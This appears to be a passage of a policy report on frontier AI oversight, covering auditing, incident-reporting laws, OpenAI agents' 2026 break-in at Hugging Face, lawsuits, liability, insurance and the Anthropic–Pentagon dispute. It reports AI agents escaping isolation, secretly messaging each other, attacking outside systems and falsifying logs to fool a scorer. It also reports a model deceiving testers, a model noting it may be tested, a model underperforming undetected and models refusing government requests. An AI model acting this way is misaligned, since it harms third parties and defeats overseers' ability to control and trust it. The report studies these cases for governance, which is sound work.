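The groups with the most experience of frontier models are mainly evaluators. METR, which measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers to grant it access. In 2025 OpenAI gave METR unusually deep access to GPT-5, sharing the model's written reasoning and answering questions about how it had been trained. In return, OpenAI required the right to review and approve METR's report before publication, so readers cannot know what the report would have contained without that review.

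In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic against releasing that version, even internally, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic retrained the model and published the advice, though Apollo had no power to make it do either. In early 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, because the model often remarked that it might be in a test and Apollo would have needed much more time to design better tests. An auditor with a legal deadline might feel obliged to give a verdict anyway.

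AVERI, which Miles Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI, promotes auditing but doesn't plan to conduct audits itself. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a short audit that relies heavily on information the company supplies, and the highest is continuous checking designed to catch a company actively trying to deceive. If audit reports included their assurance level, readers could tell a brief look at documents from a deep investigation.

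Accounting firms have the staff for compliance audits and are used to sampling records, testing controls and keeping evidence. AB 1405 largely exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's own. But these firms know much less about frontier models, and some do a lot of business with the developers. PwC, for example, became OpenAI's largest business customer and its first reseller in 2024. PwC's professional rules might bar it from auditing OpenAI, but it is less clear whether a reseller has a "financial interest" in its supplier under the Illinois law. Most likely, accountants will partner with specialists, with the accountants checking the records and the specialists examining the models.

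Better access would help all of these evaluators. Anthropic proposes that evaluators see unredacted risk reports, use the developer's most capable models and get reasonable answers to their questions. They would then publish a review stating whether they agree with the company's estimate of the risk, and the company could keep only confidential details out of it. This goes well beyond the Illinois audit, because the evaluator would judge whether the company's conclusions are right. Outsiders who examine a model without permission have much less protection. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, lists claims for breach of contract or copyright infringement among the main risks they face.

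Audits would require fairly few people. If each took ten specialists three months, auditing ten developers annually would take 25 person-years of work a year, while UK AISI alone has more than 100 technical staff. At $250,000 a year per specialist, each audit would cost about $625,000, less than Illinois's $1 million maximum penalty for skipping the first audit. It is harder to find people who know frontier models well, have no recent ties to the company being audited and would rather audit a developer than work for one.

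The White House accord's signers need auditors by the end of December 2026 and the first Illinois audits begin in 2028, but California's register does not open until 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Trials in 2027 would give auditors practice and show which promises in the current frameworks nobody can check.

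## Incidents, lawsuits and liability

A yearly audit will miss some problems. When one causes harm, outsiders may learn of it because the company discloses it, a law makes the company report it, an employee speaks up or the victim notices. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim noticed first, and no reporting law clearly applied.

### Mandatory reports

Under California's SB 53, a developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). From January 2027, New York's law will allow 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", which its Code of Practice sets at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity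 breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois use the same definition. It covers four kinds of event, three of which require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

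A report can be very short. The text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack requires the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries that don't name the companies.

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report surprising behaviour and security failures before anyone gets hurt, even when the model is not public. They suggest a brief notice first and the details later, so staff can deal with the emergency. They also warn against tying reports to risk assessments that companies can skip, because a company could then avoid reporting by not looking for problems.

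### Whistleblowers

SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who report safety risks or breaches of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, and a whistleblower who wins in court can recover legal fees. But the protection mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a break-in must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking and is less useful when the dangerous conduct is legal. In the EU, general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

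Companies have sometimes discouraged staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. It dropped the terms after the news site Vox revealed them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

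| Date in 2026 | Who knew or did what |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another |
| 27 June | A second alert reaches OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the testing continue |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |
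| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes an alert in June, which means OpenAI had its first warning more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The on-call staff who received it decided that the tests did not need to stop, and the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know that agents were leaving messages for one another. OpenAI seems to have learned that it was the attacker almost by accident. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

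Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by then. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of intent would make prosecution difficult, because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to break in.

California's reporting law didn't help either. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the clause on deception could have applied. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that they had, and that about 7% of the logs it examined contained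 small falsifications. But the agents were trying to fool the test's scorer, and the state could still argue that the incident did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In Europe, the duty to report applies to models on the market, but an internal research model caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved and copied some private data, so the European Commission could argue that the duty applied.

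### METR's investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the best outside account, exists because OpenAI invited it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, carried out the investigation over six days at OpenAI in July and August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models, and they relied heavily on AI to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts.

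They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face had thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to prevent another. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the cuts were not important to its conclusions. METR admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

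METR could explain what the agents did but could not determine whether managers should have stopped them. It has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these investigations would look for the training that taught a model to misbehave, judge whether the developer's fix would work, and could take months.

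### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

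Some of the delay may have occurred because OpenAI did not know about the breach. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI and others identified attacks on foreign government databases of health information only after the Hugging Face break-in. If the Australian case is one of these attacks, nobody recognised the breach for several weeks. But the government still could not check its systems or warn patients until September.

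Australia's data-breach law would not have closed this gap, because it requires the organisation that holds personal data to report a serious breach, and here that organisation did not know there was anything to report. California's law requires a developer to report to the state government but not to the victim, and it probably would not cover a breach that injured nobody. OpenAI was best placed to act, since it could search its own records and contact the Australian government. A duty to notify the owner of any system that a developer's agents enter without permission would have covered both this case and the Hugging Face case.

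### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and on 16 November sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two broad, old laws.

The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure conditions under constant watch, while removing safeguards, breaking its own policies and ignoring signs of escape. The second is the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet.

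He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, and says it answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He said OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and will keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

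He has a point about rivals, since Anthropic, Google and Meta have also admitted that their models entered other organisations' systems, but that isn't a defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people. Suing the company that gave METR access may lead the next developer to investigate quietly. But if disclosure protected a company from lawsuits, the company could publish a frank report after each accident without changing anything.

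The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of two defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations differently in deception cases. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

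The court orders Bonta wants could matter more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, and the state can use the lawsuit to demand documents and question managers under oath about what they knew in May, which METR had agreed not to investigate. The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the deception claim, because the state must show substantial interference with a public right, and the victims known so far are particular organisations.

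Other states are acting too. Alabama has sent a subpoena over the break-in, and 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. At least eight states were already suing over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to users.

### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before Bonta, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same court. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They include Public Citizen, a consumer group, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online.

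Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws much of its argument from statements by the companies' own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly". The plaintiffs argue that a company has no right to keep building a product that it expects might kill people and admits it cannot reliably control. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call several practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI.

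A complete halt is unlikely. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it allowed an organisation to count staff time diverted to fighting the disputed practice as a loss. The plaintiffs must then persuade a judge that building frontier models is unlawful or unfair, although SB 53 regulates this work on the assumption that it will continue. Judges can also decline to issue orders under this law that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy. The plaintiffs have a better chance of winning a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents without proper isolation.

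The suit may also make executives more careful about what they say. If candid warnings are used as evidence for shutting a company down, its lawyers will advise executives against giving more of them.

### How liability changes behaviour

Both lawsuits mainly seek court orders. Ordinary liability works through compensation, and the prospect of paying it can influence a company before anything goes wrong. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident this year from 5% to 1%. It would reduce the expected damage from $50 million to $10 million, saving $40 million. A developer that must pay for all the damage will buy the safeguard, while one that never pays has no financial reason to. Officials don't have to know which safeguard works, because the developer makes that calculation with its own information.

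A victim who sues for negligence must show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, which courts apply to activities such as blasting, the company is liable even if it took care. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged harms includes both kinds of claim, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

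The victim must still prove what caused the harm. If a terrorist uses a chatbot, several textbooks and a friend's advice to make a weapon, it is hard to show that the harm would not have happened without the chatbot. The developer holds the conversation logs, if there are any, and can also blame the criminal. In the example above, if victims could prove their case only one time in four, the safeguard would save the developer an expected $10 million, so it would no longer be worth $20 million.

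Liability is weakest against the very large accidents that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more than it has and its shareholders lose only what they invested. For example, a developer with $50 billion could cause a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A safeguard that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of disaster from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 would prevent $500 million of expected damage. But it would save the developer only $25 million in expected damages, less than the safeguard costs, because bankruptcy would wipe out the rest of the debt.

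The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for such risks after smaller accidents. If the carelessness behind the Hugging Face break-in had also carried a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster, a court would add $10 million in punitive damages. Companies would then owe the money while they could still pay it. But nobody knows how to estimate that probability, and American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The proposal also requires the victim to sue, and Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to.

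### What insurers will cover

Insurance could strengthen liability by making companies pay for risk every year. An insurer that would have to cover an accident has reason to inspect a company before insuring it and to charge careless companies more.

Insurers have been cautious about covering AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude claims over generative AI from general business liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to do so. Specialist firms sell separate cover for losses such as an AI system's errors or data leaks, which mostly helps businesses that use AI. One of these firms, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has offered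 up to $50 million in cover for damage by AI agents.

Frontier developers need much more insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of the $1 billion accident in the example. The non-profits' complaint cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

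The United States addressed a similar problem with nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the act, each operator buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. The law limits the industry's liability to the combined total, roughly $16 billion, and leaves Congress to decide how to deal with any further damage. A similar fund for AI would guarantee victims some money and give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety. But fewer than a dozen large frontier developers would share the cost, which the nuclear industry spreads across about 90 reactors, and the cap would leave the public to bear the worst losses.

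## Disputes between governments and their AI suppliers

A company that sells AI to a government can attach conditions to the sale that limit what public officials do. A government can also use its spending to change how a company behaves. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, each tried to impose conditions on the other. Their dispute has led to two conflicting court rulings.

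### How a usage policy binds a government

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model. Government agencies sometimes accept one indirectly. The Pentagon, for example, got Claude through the platforms of companies that had agreed to Anthropic's policy. An official who broke the policy might not break any law but could put the platform company in breach of its contract with Anthropic.

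Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses a target and attacks it without a human decision.

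Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. Once it had supplied a model, it could not change the model or shut it down. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts either, and nobody else outside the government could check whether the government was keeping its promise to observe the bans. If an officer had used Claude for a banned purpose, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or from the Pentagon itself. It could then have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model.

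Officials find it harder to ignore a limit that a company trains into a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's requests, perhaps because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Governments also set contract terms, and a government that buys enough can change an industry's practices without passing a law. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Any company that wanted the Pentagon's business would have to give up its own limits on lawful uses.

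Many uses of AI count as "lawful". No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite it. American agencies have also bought records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. An analyst can study only a few people's records at a time, whereas an AI system could combine and search the records of millions.

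### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy already contained both bans, and the Pentagon recorded no security concern about them.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

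Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Later, in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

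On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

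### The ban and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, both Pentagon contractors, from renting Anthropic the computers it runs on. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of the order.

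Hours after the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said it included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. The published terms allowed use for all lawful purposes. They barred OpenAI's models from directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the limit would loosen if the department loosened its policy. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety systems running. After criticism, it announced a further clause against the deliberate surveillance of Americans.

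Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, but he had a point about autonomous weapons, because a contract that only repeats current policy gives no protection if that policy changes. The surveillance clause is more awkward for the Pentagon, because accepting such a limit from OpenAI makes it less clear why Anthropic's version made the company a danger.

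The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. Michael emailed Amodei that same day about a new draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | Defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
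| --- | --- | --- |
| Year of origin | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |
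| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 to 1 |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the first designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her ruling "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

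Her final judgment in August rested on three main grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's own memo justifying the designation complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- **Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no chance to respond before acting, and the company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.
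- **The procurement law.** Congress wrote it to stop covert sabotage, and a company that openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. The Pentagon also skipped required steps. For example, the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

Lin also found that the government's reasons had changed. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed it had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. It conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other opaque AI models, so the case depended on whether officials trusted the company. But Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

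The D.C. Circuit saw the same dispute differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into its models, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had also left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

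Katsas rejected the free-speech claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation. He rejected the due-process claim because the department promptly told Anthropic of its decision and let the company contest it afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

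The courts differed partly because the two laws are worded differently. A company with a top-secret clearance is hard to call "an adversary", the term in one law, but it is certainly "any person", the term in the other. Training a model to refuse some requests could also count more easily as manipulating a product than as subverting it. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, which the difference between the laws cannot explain.

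Lin has the stronger evidence on motive because she could quote the officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" before anyone had written the risk assessment. The D.C. Circuit majority has a better argument about the technology than Michael did, since a model can refuse an order without outside intervention. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, which should catch most such refusals. Tests can miss some, as OpenAI's work on Astra showed when the model underperformed undetected, but that is a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly rather than to single out Anthropic.

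### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it had in mind.

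The full D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

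The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). But Lin's judgment blocked two wider measures, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

### What the break revealed about dependence

The Pentagon called Anthropic an unacceptable threat but gave itself 180 days to stop using Claude. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the transition. The delay makes more sense if Claude was useful and hard to replace quickly than if officials expected sabotage.

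The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February, the day after the ban. Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military find targets, was reportedly running Claude at the time, according to a June article in The Next Web. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but also that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school. A supplier that does not know how its model was used cannot check whether its customer is following its policy.

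The war also weakened Anthropic's position in court. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a conflict.

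Officials kept seeking Anthropic's help after the designation. In April the company briefed several agencies on Mythos, its new model for finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was removing Anthropic's older models elsewhere at the time.

Anthropic's refusal could delay a use of AI but probably could not prevent it, because OpenAI was willing to sell on terms the Pentagon accepted. Any single company's usage policy has this weakness, unless its model can do something that no competitor's can. But a second supplier also undermines the Pentagon's case for harsh measures, since a customer with a good alternative can switch to it.

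Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of its July 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the dispute, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government threatened Anthropic with a much larger loss for keeping a safety limit than the company could face for breaking one under California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

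### The Defense Production Act threat

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers' orders. The government can therefore exert some control over what a company produces without owning the company. The Trump administration used the act in 2020 to get ventilators for Covid patients.

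Hegseth's threat to use the act was hard to reconcile with his threat to designate Anthropic. As the California court pointed out, an order under the act would treat the company as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Both threats make sense, however, as ways to force the company to sign.

Whether the act could override a usage policy is untested. The government would have an easier case if it demanded a model Anthropic already had and told the company to drop two contract clauses. Making Anthropic train a new model without certain refusals would be harder, because the government would be ordering engineers to create something the company did not sell. It would also depend on those engineers to do it well, and officials might struggle to tell whether a poor result came from resistance or technical difficulty.

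Hegseth never carried out this threat, but other suppliers negotiating with the Pentagon now have to consider that if they refuse a sale, the government might compel it.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a war, and courts can hear claims that an operation was illegal, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of essential technology.

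Suppose 50 drones attack a warship, and an AI system could shoot them down faster than sailors could approve each shot. Under a contract that bans autonomous weapons, the captain might need to know whether Anthropic's lawyers consider this a banned use. If the contract is unclear, people could die while the captain waits for an answer. The government can reasonably want to settle such questions before it relies on a product, and to reject the product if it can't settle them.

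The democratic argument is weaker for secret programmes. Voters cannot judge a surveillance system they have never heard of, and the government's own lawyers usually decide whether it is lawful before any court reviews it. The supplier may be one of the few parties outside the agency able to object.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product cannot safely do. An aircraft maker can warn an air force not to fly above a certain speed without trying to control its operations. Anthropic had evidence from training and testing that Claude was unreliable for autonomous weapons. A company should also be free to refuse work it thinks wrong, as long as the customer can go elsewhere, and Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

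The reliability argument would no longer hold if a later model made fewer targeting mistakes than human crews do, and Anthropic would then have to lift its ban or defend it on moral grounds. Its objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, would get stronger as the technology improves, because a more capable system could watch more people. Surveillance is therefore better addressed by public law than by a supplier's safety warning.

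The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude and that Anthropic may refuse to sell it. They disagree about whether the government may also punish Anthropic for refusing. If it may, a company that sells to the government cannot safely keep any limit that officials dislike, even one based on sound engineering.

A third view is that Congress should set the limits on military AI, rather than the Pentagon or its suppliers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, has argued for this. A statute could state which weapons need a human decision and when an agency may use AI to search Americans' data. It would apply whichever company supplied the model, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by switching from Anthropic to OpenAI. Congress could also give inspectors access to classified systems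 to check how models are used, since suppliers cannot see this themselves.

Congress would have to write rules on military AI carefully. A broad ban on autonomous weapons might forbid a ship's defences against drones, while a narrow one might miss new methods. Congress is also slow, and has not passed even a general law on frontier AI. Until it acts, the limits on military AI will come from Pentagon policy and private contracts. Congress could at least require the Pentagon to publish the restrictions in its AI contracts, redacted where necessary, so that voters know which limits officials have accepted and which they have refused.

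## Cooperation between rival companies on safety and pace

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. A developer that slows down for safety could likewise lose customers and investors to rivals that keep going. Companies could slow down together, but each would have to trust the others to do so, and competition law limits what they can agree to.

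### Why each company keeps racing

Suppose companies A and B have equally good models, and each must decide whether to slow down for six months of safety work. A company's market position is worth 4 points if the two stay level, 7 if it pulls ahead and 1 if it falls behind. Each company that slows down also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 1 point to both. The numbers are invented. The table gives A's total first and then B's.

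| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A races | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 8 points by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. They both race and get 4 points each, although they would get 6 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to slow down doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

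Verification can solve this problem if it is quick. Suppose the points build up evenly over the six months, and B will go back to racing as soon as inspectors find that A has cheated. If they catch A after three months, A earns points at the higher rate for half the time and at the lower rate for the rest, for a total of 6, the same as if it had kept its promise. If they catch A sooner, cheating leaves it worse off.

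How well a penalty deters cheating also depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it. With a 50% chance of getting caught, a 5-point fine reduces a cheat's average payoff by 2.5 points, from 8 to 5.5. A would then slow down even if B raced. But if the chance of getting caught is only one in ten, the average reduction is 0.5 points and cheating is worthwhile again.

A large lead can make both unnecessary. If A is a year ahead, it can stop for six months and still be in front, so its position is worth 7 points whether or not it slows down, and slowing down adds a point. Anthropic's promise to delay if it is clearly ahead of its rivals fits this case.

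The example leaves out some difficulties. A company that thinks accidents are very unlikely has no reason to agree to a joint slowdown. If a model can help build its successor, a few weeks of cheating might produce a lasting lead, in which case inspectors would have to work much faster than the example suggests.

### What the Frontier Model Forum does

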